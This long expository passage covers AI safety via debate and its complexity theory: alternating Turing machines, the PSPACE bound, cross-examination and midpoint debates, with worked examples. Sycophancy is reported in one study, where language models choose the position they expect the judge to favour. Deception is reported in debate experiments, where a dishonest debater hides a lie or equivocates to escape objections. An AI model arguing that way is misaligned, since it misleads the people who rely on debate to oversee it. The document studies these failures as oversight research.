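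There is a more general reason to doubt that short strategies always exist. Suppose that they did, so that Alice could write a winning strategy for any true formula as circuits of polynomial size. Then two statements would be enough for any debate:

1. Alice writes down her circuits.
2. Bob, who has read them, writes down the values of all his variables.
3. The judge runs the circuits on Bob's values to get Alice's replies, and then evaluates the formula.

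Suppose Alice could always write down her whole strategy in polynomial length, and the judge could check it against Bob's choices in polynomial time. If the formula is true, Alice writes a winning strategy, and no choice by Bob can beat it. If the formula is false, every strategy she might write loses to some choice of values, and Bob gives those values. TQBF would then be in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which consists of the problems of the form ∃∀ with polynomial-length statements and a polynomial-time judge. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into TQBF in polynomial time, so PSPACE would equal Σ₂ᵖ. The higher levels of the hierarchy all lie inside PSPACE, so they would collapse to the second level.

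*A Critique of Sopin's "PH = PSPACE"* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and Luu, 2023) gives this proof. It examines Valerii Sopin's claim that the polynomial hierarchy contains all of PSPACE. Sopin replaced the ∃ variables with functions but did not limit their size, and written as truth tables, the functions can be exponentially large.

Bob is still necessary in the two-statement debate because even a short strategy has to work against every sequence of moves he might make. A debate of 100 moves has 2⁵⁰ such sequences, too many for the judge to try, so Bob picks the one to test.

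Short strategies would be surprising even in debates where Bob makes one challenge and Alice makes one reply. *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis* (2018) shows that if Alice always had a polynomial-size circuit for her reply, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The proof uses a theorem of Karp and Lipton, which Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, explains as a game. To decide whether Alice can reply to every challenge, we can guess a circuit that computes her replies and test it on all challenges. This turns "for every challenge there is a reply" into "there is a circuit that works for every challenge".

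But nobody has proved that the circuits must be large. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) observes that short circuits exist for all these single replies exactly when every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits. Proving that some of these replies have no short circuit would therefore settle the open question of whether every NP problem has polynomial-size circuits.

Tell also states that if circuits of a fixed polynomial size could solve every problem in PSPACE, a single message from Alice would be enough, provided that the judge could toss coins. Alice would send a circuit that computes her answers in a different proof system, where the judge asks random questions, and the judge would put those questions to the circuit instead of to her.

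### Why one refutation is enough

Irving and colleagues' holiday debate needs only two statements if the judge can compare any two destinations. In their longer version, the judge doesn't know all the relevant facts. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

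Each player picks the strongest objection to the other's claim, and the debate continues from there. "Alaska is the best destination" is a claim about every destination, so one better place refutes it. Bali is a better choice only if the traveller can get there, so one obstacle refutes Bob's answer. Neither player has needed to mention that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, or that Hawaii is warm and an American can visit it without a passport.

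For the same reason, Alice doesn't have to defend Alaska against Hawaii once Bob has chosen Bali. If Hawaii would have beaten Alaska and Bali doesn't, Bob has made a mistake, just as Alice did when she answered x₃ = 0.

This works for points that an argument needs, but if Alice offers two independent reasons for the same conclusion, refuting one leaves the other intact. In a formula, ∧ joins claims that must all be true, and Bob chooses which one to attack, while ∨ joins claims when any one of them is enough, and Alice chooses which one to defend. A player with several sufficient reasons therefore has to pick one and stay with it.

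Irving and colleagues warn that human judges may find it unnatural to judge a debate from one line of play. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered. A judge who hears one convincing point and one weak one may also keep believing the convincing point after the opponent shows that the weak one was misleading. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are harder still, since no single piece is essential. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if that confidence is too high. They say experiments are needed to find out whether such debates work.

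### Why changing one's claim must lose

Suppose that after Bob names Bali, Alice says she now prefers Hawaii. Irving and colleagues would give the win to Bob, because Alice's opening claim was about Alaska and Bali was a sufficient answer to it, even if Hawaii is better than both.

The order of the quantifiers shows what would go wrong if she could switch. The debate is about the claim

∃a ∀b "a is at least as good as b",

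where Alice has to choose a first. If she may change a after hearing b, the claim becomes

∀b ∃a "a is at least as good as b".

This is true of any set of destinations, since Alice can always name the same place as Bob. She could open with the worst destination and still win, so the judge would learn nothing from her opening.

The rule against changing an answer would be unreasonable in an ordinary conversation, because people learn from each other as they talk and should change their minds. Irving and colleagues apply it to players who already use the best arguments available, so Alice would have considered Bali before she said Alaska.

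Irving and colleagues have the debate end when a player sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. They don't end it when the judge feels certain, because the next statement may change the judge's mind. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's first statement, having forgotten about the passport, and then feel sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

### Stating the answer first

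The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits measured how much a liar gains by choosing late. The honest player did better when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit. Without that commitment, the liar in effect chose the lie after all the pixels had been revealed. Irving and colleagues also ran the games with four pixels and compared the results by who moved first. The table shows the share of games that the honest player won.

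| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without debate, the classifier that acted as judge identified the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. With four pixels, debate without commitment improved on that accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and commitment added another 25.5. The honest player did better when moving second, but commitment reduced this advantage from 17.4 points to 2.9 with four pixels, and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six.

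This was a small test, and neither player could lie about a pixel. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels with ink. Without that rule, an honest player could have shown that a digit wasn't an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

More recent work also has debaters take a position before they argue. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), several agents state their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and they debate only if they disagree. For an even number of agents and two possible answers, the paper argues by backward induction that an agent will give the wrong answer only if this immediately guarantees it a win. The first agent can't do that, and neither can the next if the first was honest, so all of them give the correct answer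 and no debate follows. The argument assumes that each agent expects the later ones to reason the same way.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the opinions of four language models on 300 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. They dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145 for the debates. Before a debate, they told a model that the judge would probably disagree with its opinion, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge was supposed to favour, even though they were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion. The actual judge, another language model, had instructions to be objective. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

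Every debater in the experiment had a fixed side, so it can't show how much commitment helps. It does show that models may commit to the position they expect the judge to like. If the judge made no mistakes, a debater who committed to a false position would lose, but these questions had no agreed right answers to check the verdicts against.

*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) proposes having the deciding system make the commitment. Before several models discuss whether a request is safe, a separate module reads the evidence and fixes a baseline decision that the discussion can't change. The paper proposes this because models judged risk accurately when they saw only the evidence, but readily gave way once they saw the debate. This safeguard suits questions that a model can answer from the evidence without a debate, but in a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge has no reliable answer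 to commit to beforehand.

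## Alternating Turing machines and the limit at PSPACE

The 2018 proof covers only one direction of the theorem. The other direction, that debates with a polynomial-time judge can decide only problems in PSPACE, also has a short proof, in which a program tries every possible debate on an input, reusing the same memory. Complexity theorists worked out this proof in the 1970s for the alternating Turing machine, an imaginary computer whose computations are debates in another form.

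### Machines that branch in two ways

An ordinary Turing machine has exactly one next step in each configuration until it halts. A nondeterministic machine may have several, so its possible computations form a tree. It accepts an input if at least one branch ends in acceptance. For a problem in NP, each branch corresponds to a candidate witness. Nondeterministic machines are theoretical devices, used to define classes of problems.

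An alternating machine has the same kind of tree but two kinds of branching state. In an existential state, one accepting successor is enough. In a universal state, every successor has to accept. To find out whether the machine accepts an input, draw the tree of all configurations that it can reach from the start, and label them from the leaves upward:

- An accepting leaf gets the label 1, and a rejecting leaf gets 0.
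- An existential configuration gets 1 if at least one of its successors has 1, and otherwise 0.
- A universal configuration gets 1 if all of its successors have 1, and otherwise 0.

The machine accepts the input if the root gets 1. When a step involves no choice, there is only one successor, and both rules copy its label.

Dexter Kozen introduced alternating Turing machines at a conference in Houston in 1976, and Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer did so independently in another paper at the same conference. *Alternation* (1981), by all three, combined the two papers. It also describes the machine as a set of parallel processes. Each process starts a new one for every possible next step, waits for their results, combines these with "or" or "and", and returns the combined value to its parent.

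Here is a machine small enough to trace. Its input is three bits, and the head starts on the first.

1. In state E, which is existential, the head stays where it is or moves one cell to the right. The machine then enters state U.
2. In state U, which is universal, the head again stays or moves one cell to the right. The machine then enters state R.
3. In state R, the machine reads the bit under the head, accepts if it is 1 and rejects if it is 0.

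On the input 011, the labels are as follows.

```
E, cell 1: 1
├── U, cell 1: 0
│   ├── R, cell 1: 0
│   └── R, cell 2: 1
└── U, cell 2: 1
    ├── R, cell 2: 1
    └── R, cell 3: 1
```

The machine accepts, because moving right in state E leads to a universal configuration whose successors both accept. On the input 101, the four leaves are labeled 1, 0, 0, 1. Each universal configuration has a 0 below it, so both are labeled 0, and so is the root. The machine rejects 101 even though half of its branches accept. If U were existential too, the machine would accept 101.

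In larger machines, some branches may never halt, so Chandra and colleagues add a third label for configurations that are still undecided. A universal configuration with one rejecting successor gets 0 even if another successor runs forever, because no later step could change the result. For a machine with a time limit, a clock is simpler. If the first T(n) steps of the machine's tree are enough to show acceptance whenever it accepts an input, a clock can reject on any branch still running after T(n) steps without changing the answer.

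The 1981 definition also allows negating states, which have one successor and reverse its label. In a debate, this would mean that Alice and Bob swap sides partway through. Chandra and colleagues show that a machine can do without negating states. It records whether the number of reversals so far is odd. While that number is odd, the machine swaps the roles of existential and universal states, and of accepting and rejecting states.

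### From a debate to a machine and back

Suppose a debate about a language L has k statements of m bits each and a judge H. An alternating machine can simulate this debate by writing the transcript one bit at a time. It writes Alice's bits in existential states and Bob's in universal states. It then runs H on the input and the transcript, without branching, and accepts if H outputs 1.

When the transcript is complete, the configuration's label is the judge's verdict. Each earlier configuration gets its label from the configurations that can follow it, using "or" where Alice moves and "and" where Bob moves, just as positions in the game get their values. The machine therefore accepts x exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. It takes about km steps to write the transcript, plus the judge's running time, so it runs in polynomial time.

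In *Alternation*, a lecture with the same title as the 1981 paper, Minea (2019) builds an alternating Turing machine that decides whether a Boolean formula is as short as possible. The machine universally writes a shorter formula, existentially writes values for the variables, and accepts if the two formulas differ on those values. It corresponds to the earlier debate about shorter formulas.

The opposite conversion turns an alternating machine M with a polynomial time limit T into a debate. Alice chooses the next step in existential states, and Bob chooses it in universal states. Sudan presents debates in this form, with an audience that watches two candidates choose the machine's steps and takes its final state as the verdict.

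The transcript only needs to list the choices. The judge starts M on the input, looks up the next choice whenever M has more than one possible step, and declares Alice the winner if M accepts. If M has two possible steps in every configuration, its tree can have 2ᵀ leaves, but the judge replays only one path of at most T steps.

Earlier choices may determine whose turn it is, because one branch can lead to an existential state and another to a universal one. Barrington and Maciel point out that strict turns are unnecessary as long as everyone can tell who moves next. If the designer wants a fixed order, both players can name a choice at every step, and the judge uses only the choice of the player who controls the current state.

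In the debate for the small machine, Alice says "stay" or "right", Bob answers "stay" or "right", and the judge reads one bit of the input. On 011, Alice says "right" and wins whatever Bob answers. On 101, Bob wins by saying the opposite of what Alice said, which leaves the head on the 0 in the middle.

Debates with a polynomial-time judge therefore decide exactly the problems that alternating machines decide in polynomial time. This means one can write a debate as an ordinary program with two extra instructions, "Alice chooses" and "Bob chooses". The judge's work is the program's running time along a single path. Chandra and colleagues remarked that some problems seem easier to program this way, though they didn't know whether programming languages would ever include alternation.

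### Why debates stay inside PSPACE

Suppose a debate has k statements of m bits each and a polynomial-time judge H, where k and m are at most polynomial in the length of the input x. Given a transcript t, which may be unfinished, the following program works out who can win from that point.

```
function value(t):
    if t contains k statements:
        return H(x, t)

    if Alice moves next:
        for each m-bit string s:
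            if value(t followed by s) = 1:
                return 1
        return 0

    if Bob moves next:
        for each m-bit string s:
            if value(t followed by s) = 0:
                return 0
        return 1
```

The program computes the value of a position by following the rules that define it, so it returns 1 on the empty transcript exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, and therefore decides L without debaters.

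To show that L is in PSPACE, we must check that the program uses only polynomial memory. It needs the following:

- One copy of the current transcript takes km bits. Before a call, the program adds a statement at the end, and when the call returns, it replaces that statement with the next string in order. After the last string, it deletes the statement and goes back one level.
- A counter for the number of statements in the transcript takes about log₂ k bits. It also tells the program whose turn it is.
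- The judge needs some memory of its own. This is at most polynomial, because H can't write to more cells than it has steps. The program erases this memory before it judges the next transcript.

The program doesn't need to store the results of finished branches. If it is still trying Alice's possible statements at some level, every earlier one returned 0, since a 1 would have ended the loop. Likewise, if it is still trying Bob's, every earlier one returned 1.

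With 100 statements of 1,000 bits each, the transcript takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, while the tree has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves. If each player makes 50 of the statements, even a program that ends its loops early and always tries the best statement first would have to visit 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves, because it must check the winner's strategy against every possible reply. But PSPACE doesn't limit time, so the proof is complete.

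If every call kept its own copy of the transcript so far, the 100 levels would together store 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5,050,000 bits, which is more than necessary. Minea makes the same comparison for machines. A search that stores a whole configuration at every level of a T-step computation needs memory proportional to T², while one that stores only the choices needs memory proportional to T. Both are polynomial, so the theorem about debates holds either way.

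The limit is useful for checking a proposed debate. Some problems provably need exponential memory. If someone offers a debate for one of these, either the correctness argument contains a mistake or the debate breaks a condition that the proof of the limit relies on.

### Answering by delegation

The program evaluates a transcript by recursively evaluating longer transcripts and combining the results, without holding a debate. PSPACE can therefore also be described as the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve.

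Irving and colleagues match the two descriptions to two proposals for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer directly. Games of polynomial length correspond to debate, and recursion corresponds to amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer itself, which lets it help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues say they came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

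In theory, debate and amplification should have similar power, but they can need very different depths. The holiday debate takes only two statements. A person who delegates the question and can compare only two places at a time needs something like a knockout tournament, which takes 20 rounds for a million destinations. Irving and colleagues point out that debate loses this advantage if the part of the amplification system that asks subquestions is trained to expose mistakes in the answers, as Bob does.

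### The results of 1981

Chandra and colleagues related alternating machines to ordinary ones under general limits on time and memory. In the table, EXPTIME contains the problems that an ordinary machine can decide in exponential time (2 raised to some fixed power of n), and EXPSPACE contains those it can decide with exponential memory. ATIME(T) contains the problems that alternating machines decide in time T. DSPACE(S) and NSPACE(S) contain those that deterministic and nondeterministic machines, respectively, decide with memory S. The last two rows ignore constant factors and assume that T and S are at least n.

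| Alternating machines with | Result |
|---|---|
| logarithmic memory | decide exactly P |
| polynomial time | decide exactly PSPACE |
| polynomial memory | decide exactly EXPTIME |
| exponential time | decide exactly EXPSPACE |
| time T | ATIME(T) ⊆ DSPACE(T) |
| time S² | NSPACE(S) ⊆ ATIME(S²) |

P is contained in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in EXPSPACE. Adding alternation to a Turing machine moves the class of problems it can decide within each time or memory limit up by exactly one class. Logarithmic memory, which normally gives a class inside P, therefore gives all of P, and polynomial time gives PSPACE.

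The search with a single transcript proves that ATIME(T) ⊆ DSPACE(T). The last row gives the other half of the theorem about debates, and its proof repeatedly halves a long computation. Together, the two rows imply Savitch's 1970 theorem that an ordinary machine can simulate a nondeterministic machine with memory S in memory proportional to S². For example, a computation with 1,000 memory cells becomes a debate of roughly a million steps, and searching that debate takes roughly a million cells.

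The rows about memory need a different method, because a machine with little memory can still run for a very long time. Suppose we extend the small machine so that the head chooses 100 times between staying and moving right before it reads a bit. The tree then has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. But after i choices the head can only be on one of i + 1 cells, so the machine has just 5,151 different configurations before it reads the bit, even if we count its record of the number of choices made. Most of these configurations appear many times in the tree, and each has the same label wherever it appears.

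A program can therefore list the configurations once, label the ones that halt, and go through the list repeatedly until no label changes. A machine with memory S has a number of configurations at most exponential in S, so this takes time exponential in S. If the memory is logarithmic in n, the time is polynomial in n. But the program has to store a label for every configuration, whereas the recursive search stores only one path.

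In the other direction, alternation lets a machine with very little memory check a computation too large for it to store. *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs* (Goldberg, 2022) shows this with a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Alice and Bob start at the output gate and move backwards. Alice chooses which input to follow at each "or" gate, and Bob chooses at each "and" gate. When they reach a constant, Alice wins if it is 1 and Bob wins if it is 0. If the output is 1, Alice can always stay on gates with the value 1, and Bob can do the same with 0 if the output is 0. The judge only has to remember the current gate, which takes 20 bits in a circuit with a million gates.

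For exponential time, a similar game uses a table of the whole computation, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. The entry under the machine's head also records its internal state. The table is too large to write down, but polynomially many bits can identify one entry. Alice claims that an entry in the last row shows the machine accepting. In Minea's version, she then states the contents of the three neighbouring entries in the row above, and Bob picks one to dispute. They continue upwards until they reach the first row, where the judge can compare the disputed entry with the input.

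In each round, the judge also checks that Alice's three entries would produce the entry below them. If the entry below is wrong, the three can't all be right, so Bob can always pick a wrong one. If it is right, Alice can tell the truth. The judge only has to remember the row, the column and the symbol in dispute, but the game lasts for as many rounds as the computation has steps.

### Changing the conditions

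The proof that debates stay inside PSPACE assumes that the number of statements is polynomial. With exponentially many statements, the transcript no longer fits in polynomial memory, and what the debate can decide depends on the judge. If the judge remembers only polynomially many bits, debates decide the problems in EXPTIME, which include deciding who wins board games that can last for exponentially many moves. If the judge reads the entire exponentially long transcript, in time polynomial in its length, debates decide the problems in EXPSPACE. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. Most complexity theorists expect EXPTIME to be larger than PSPACE as well, but nobody has proved it.

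A judge's short memory doesn't lower the limit when the number of statements is polynomial. Irving and colleagues imagine a person who listens to a debate of 100 statements but can follow only three at a time. They say debates with such judges can still decide all of PSPACE if the statements have polynomial size, because the debaters can repeat whatever the judge needs. They add that people may find this unnatural and make more mistakes.

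Letting H run for exponential time wouldn't raise the limit either, as long as H still used only polynomial memory. The search program would still work, because it can reuse the judge's memory for each transcript. But the debate would be unnecessary, since this judge could run the search itself.

Coin tosses don't let debates decide more problems as long as both debaters see the results. Suppose Alice can win with probability at least 2/3 when the answer is yes and at most 1/3 when it is no. The search program can try both results of every toss and average Alice's probabilities of winning. It takes the largest probability where Alice moves and the smallest where Bob moves. With r tosses, every probability is a multiple of 1/2ʳ and fits into r + 1 bits. The program needs one such number at each level, so polynomial memory is still enough. Barrington and Maciel note, however, that a judge who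 tosses coins can decide every PSPACE problem with Alice alone, if the judge accepts a small chance of error.

The theorem also requires a single judge for inputs of every length. The 2026 result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, on judges that read very few bits, is stated for a larger class, PSPACE/poly. In this class, the procedure may use extra information of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The class includes problems that no algorithm can solve, because the extra information doesn't have to be computable.

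It matters more that both players can see everything. Suppose the small machine's states are in the opposite order, so Bob moves the head first and Alice second. On input 101, Alice wins by copying Bob, since the head then ends on the first or last bit. If she has to choose without knowing his move, neither player has a winning strategy, as with simultaneous moves in the four-variable game. The search program would still return 1, because it looks for Alice's best reply to each of Bob's moves separately, even though she can't give different replies to moves she can't tell apart.

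The length of the statements matters even if there are only two. NEXP is the class of problems for which a yes answer has an exponentially long witness that a procedure can check in exponential time. It contains EXPTIME, and therefore PSPACE. To debate such a problem, Alice writes out a complete table of the checking procedure's work, with the input and the witness in its first row. Bob names one error in the table, which might be an entry that doesn't follow from the three above it, a miscopied bit of the input, or a final row that doesn't accept. If the judge can go straight to any entry, it needs to look at only a few, so polynomial time is enough. This works only because Alice can't change the table once she knows where Bob will look.

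### Questioning a copy of the debater

No debater can write an exponentially long statement, but *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, introduced a rule that has a similar effect. In 2019, their team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of non-expert judges. One debater was honest, and the other defended a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could often escape an objection by using a vague phrase in two senses.

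One of these debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could pick whichever meaning suited the objection, and the honest one had only 250 characters to explain the problem.

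Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater cross-examine the opponent. The debater questions a copy of the opponent as they were when they made an earlier claim. The copy doesn't know what happened afterwards, so it can't adapt its answer to the coming objection. The debater may ask several times and quote any one of the answers in the debate.

A computation whose configurations are too long to fit in the transcript illustrates the theoretical advantage. Suppose that Alice wrongly claims that it accepts. In an ordinary midpoint debate, she would state the configuration in the middle, and Bob would choose which half to dispute. Here she can describe it only vaguely. After two rounds, the descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. There can then be exponentially many versions of the middle that fit the beginning and exponentially many that fit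 the end, even if none fits both. Bob can't find out which half is wrong by asking polynomially many questions, because Alice can make up her answers as she goes along.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, as she was at the start of the debate, for any bit of any configuration. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete table of the computation, although nobody writes it down. Since Alice's claim is false, the table contains a mistake. Barnes and colleagues assume that Bob can predict the copies' answers, so he knows where the mistake is and can choose the half that contains it each time.

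The debate ends at a single step that involves only a few bits. If Alice gives the same bits as the table, the judge can see the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks a copy for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction. The copies may answer partly at random, so the table contains the answer they give more than half the time. Bob can repeat his question until he gets that answer.

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP; the proof is in a separate document. The transcript still has polynomial length, but the search program no longer works. A copy has to give the same answers however the debate later goes, so the program can't evaluate each line of play separately. It would have to track the copy's answer to every possible question, and there are 2²⁰⁰ possible 200-bit questions.

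The result assumes that Bob knows what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making both debaters copies of the same system, but two copies that spend their effort on different sides of a question may not know the same things. Barnes and colleagues also think a sufficiently evasive and inconsistent debater might still defeat the rule in practice.

Human debaters cannot be copied. Instead, a debater who thinks the opponent's answer has changed can go back to the earlier round, have the opponent commit to one answer, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a player who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. Another option is to give each debater a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the earlier claim and answers the same question. Alice's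 partner then guesses which of the two answers came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this version when they described it.

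## Building a debate from a long computation by its midpoints

The search program in the last section proves that debates can't decide anything outside PSPACE. Proving the converse requires a short debate about a computation that may run for exponentially many steps. Alice says what the computation looks like halfway through, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the half he chose until one step is left, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues suggest that a long argument can become a short debate in the same way, if one side states what the first half concludes and the players then choose which half to discuss.

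### The longest possible run

Suppose a machine M has S bits of memory, q internal states and an input of length n that it can read but not change. Besides the memory contents, head position and internal state, a configuration now also records where the machine is reading the input. The number of configurations is therefore at most

2^S × S × n × q.

If S is at least log₂ n, then S and n are both at most 2^S, so the product is at most q × 2^(3S). Complexity theorists write this bound as 2^O(S), meaning 2 raised to at most a constant times S. In practice the extra factors are small. For example, the first section's machine, with ten states and 100 cells, has fewer than 2¹¹⁰ configurations.

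A deterministic machine that halts never repeats a configuration, but a branching machine can return to an earlier one and still accept later. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run that also accepts. So if M accepts its input, it can do so within 2ᵏ steps, where k is at most a constant times S.

The input determines M's starting configuration, but M may have many accepting configurations. Barrington and Maciel have M clean up its memory before it accepts, which leaves only one. Chandra and colleagues have their alternating machine guess the accepting configuration. In a debate, Alice would name it in her opening statement.

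### The rules

Every claim in the debate has the form "configuration c leads to configuration d within 2ᵏ steps", or Rₖ(c, d) for short. At the start, c is the starting configuration and d is the accepting one. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice names a configuration m. She thereby claims that c leads to m within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps and that m leads to d within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps.
2. Bob disputes one of these two claims.
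3. The disputed claim replaces the old one, and k goes down by 1.

When k reaches 0, the judge checks whether c and d are the same or M can get from c to d in one step. If either is true, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. Barrington and Maciel call this the Savitch game, after Walter Savitch, who used the same recursion in a 1970 algorithm.

The judge's whole procedure is short:

```
function judge(c, d, transcript):
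    for each round (m, half) in the transcript:
        if m is not a configuration of M:
            return 0
        if half = "first":
            d := m
        if half = "second":
            c := m
    if c = d or M can get from c to d in one step:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The judge accepts c = d because a run may have fewer than 2ᵏ steps. Once the run has ended, Alice can name the accepting configuration as the next midpoint.

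### Why the right side can always win

The proof rests on one fact: Rₖ(c, d) is true exactly when there is an m for which Rₖ₋₁(c, m) and Rₖ₋₁(m, d) are both true. To see this, take a run from c to d of at most 2ᵏ steps. If it has more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, let m be the configuration after 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them, so that at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ remain. If it is shorter, let m be d. In the other direction, joining a run from c to m and a run from m to d, each of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, gives a run from c to d of at most 2ᵏ steps. (This fact also turns the debate into a formula, although the obvious way of writing it doubles the length at every level.)

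Now we can prove by induction on k that Alice has a winning strategy if Rₖ(c, d) is true and that Bob has one if it is false.

If k = 0, no rounds remain. The judge checks the claim directly, so the right player wins.

Suppose the statement holds for k − 1, and consider a debate about Rₖ(c, d).

- If the claim is true, Alice names an m that makes both halves true. Whichever half Bob disputes, the new claim is true, and by the induction hypothesis she has a winning strategy from there.
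- If the claim is false, no m makes both halves true. Whatever Alice names, Bob can dispute a false half, and by the induction hypothesis he has a winning strategy from there.

This proves that the debate is correct. It doesn't matter how often Alice lies about the midpoints, because a false claim always has at least one false half.

When M doesn't accept, Bob can choose the correct half to dispute without counting steps. He disputes the first half if M can't reach Alice's midpoint from its starting configuration, and the second half if it can. The disputed stretch then always begins at a configuration that M can reach and ends at one that it can't. No single step leads from a reachable configuration to an unreachable one, so Bob wins at the end. Working out what M can reach may take an enormous amount of computation, and so may finding the midpoints when Alice is right.

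### Eight steps modulo 17

Irving and colleagues propose this debate for simulations, such as a physical process that runs for exponentially many steps but whose state fits into polynomial memory. A small piece of arithmetic can stand in for the simulation. Start with 1, and at each step replace the current number x by the remainder of 3x + 1 on division by 17. The first eight steps give

1 → 4 → 13 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 16 → 15.

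Each number is a configuration, and the result after eight steps is 15. Suppose Alice claims that it is 14.

This claim is about *exactly* eight steps, so the rules need a small change. Each half now has exactly half the steps, and at the end the judge no longer accepts c = d. With the original rules, Alice could win a debate for the false claim that the result is 7, because 1 leads to 7 in five steps, which is within the limit of eight.

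In the following debate, Alice lies about the result but tells the truth about every midpoint.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 leads to 14 in 8 steps | 2 | second half |
| 2 | 2 leads to 14 in 4 steps | 5 | second half |
| 3 | 5 leads to 14 in 2 steps | 16 | second half |
| end | 16 leads to 14 in 1 step | | |

The judge computes 3 × 16 + 1 = 49, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17. Alice's claim requires 14, so Bob wins.

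Alice could also try to hide the mistake earlier in the run. Working backwards from 14, she finds the correct four-step sequence 15 → 12 → 3 → 10 → 14, so in the first round she names 15 as the midpoint instead of 2. The second half is now true, and Bob would lose by disputing it. But the first half is false, because four steps from 1 lead to 2, not 15. Bob disputes that half, and Alice names 13 as its midpoint, which is correct. He then disputes the second half, and she names 6, which is also correct. That leaves the claim that 6 leads to 15 in one step. The judge computes 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, which reduces to 2, and Bob wins again.

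Alice has 17 possible midpoints in the first round. The first half is true only if she names 2, and the second half is true only if she names 15. If she names any other midpoint, both halves are false and Bob can dispute either.

Bob's choices matter most when Alice tells the truth about the midpoints. In the debate in the table, he wins only if he disputes the second half all three times. If he disputes the first half even once, the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins as long as she keeps telling the truth. If Bob chose halves by tossing a coin, he would win one time in eight here, and one time in 2¹⁰⁰ in a debate about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with a single wrong step.

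### Keeping track of the disputed half

The judge has to remember the two ends of the disputed stretch, and it is easy to write rules that make it keep the wrong ones. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains this mistake in the version dated 27 November. In the printed protocol, Bob sends 1 to accuse the first half and 0 to accuse the second, but the next round continues with the half he did not accuse. If Bob accuses the second half in the first round of the example, the debate moves on to the claim that 1 leads to 2 in four steps. That claim is true, so Alice wins even though her opening claim was false.

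The proof in the paper's appendix works only if the debate continues with the half that Bob accuses, so the protocol should presumably say that. Under the printed rule, Bob could still win by sending the opposite bit each time, so the game has the right winner under optimal play. But an honest Bob who follows the program given in the paper loses.

Under the same protocol, the judge checks the last two configurations that Alice output. In the table above, these are 5 and 16, and 5 does lead to 16. The disputed step is from 16 to 14, and 14 comes from her opening claim. A designer can catch both errors by testing the rules on a computation this small, with Alice lying only about the result.

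### A debate about 2¹⁰⁰ steps

A complete record of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, whose configurations fit into 1,000 bits each, would take more than 10³³ bits.

The debate needs 100 rounds, since halving 2¹⁰⁰ steps a hundred times leaves one step. In each round, Alice states a configuration of 1,000 bits and Bob answers with one bit. The transcript therefore has 100 × 1,001 = 100,100 bits. Bob's 100 bits pick out one of the 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The judge reads the transcript, checks that every midpoint is a legal configuration, and runs the machine for one step.

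If the designer knows only that configurations have 1,000 bits, the debate has to allow for runs of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. This takes 1,000 rounds and a transcript of 1,001,000 bits. Doubling the configuration size doubles both the number of rounds and the length of each midpoint, so the transcript becomes about four times as long. In general, its length is proportional to S².

For a problem in PSPACE, S and S² are both at most polynomial in n. The debate therefore has polynomially many statements, each of polynomial length, and its judge runs in polynomial time. This proves the first direction of the theorem without using TQBF.

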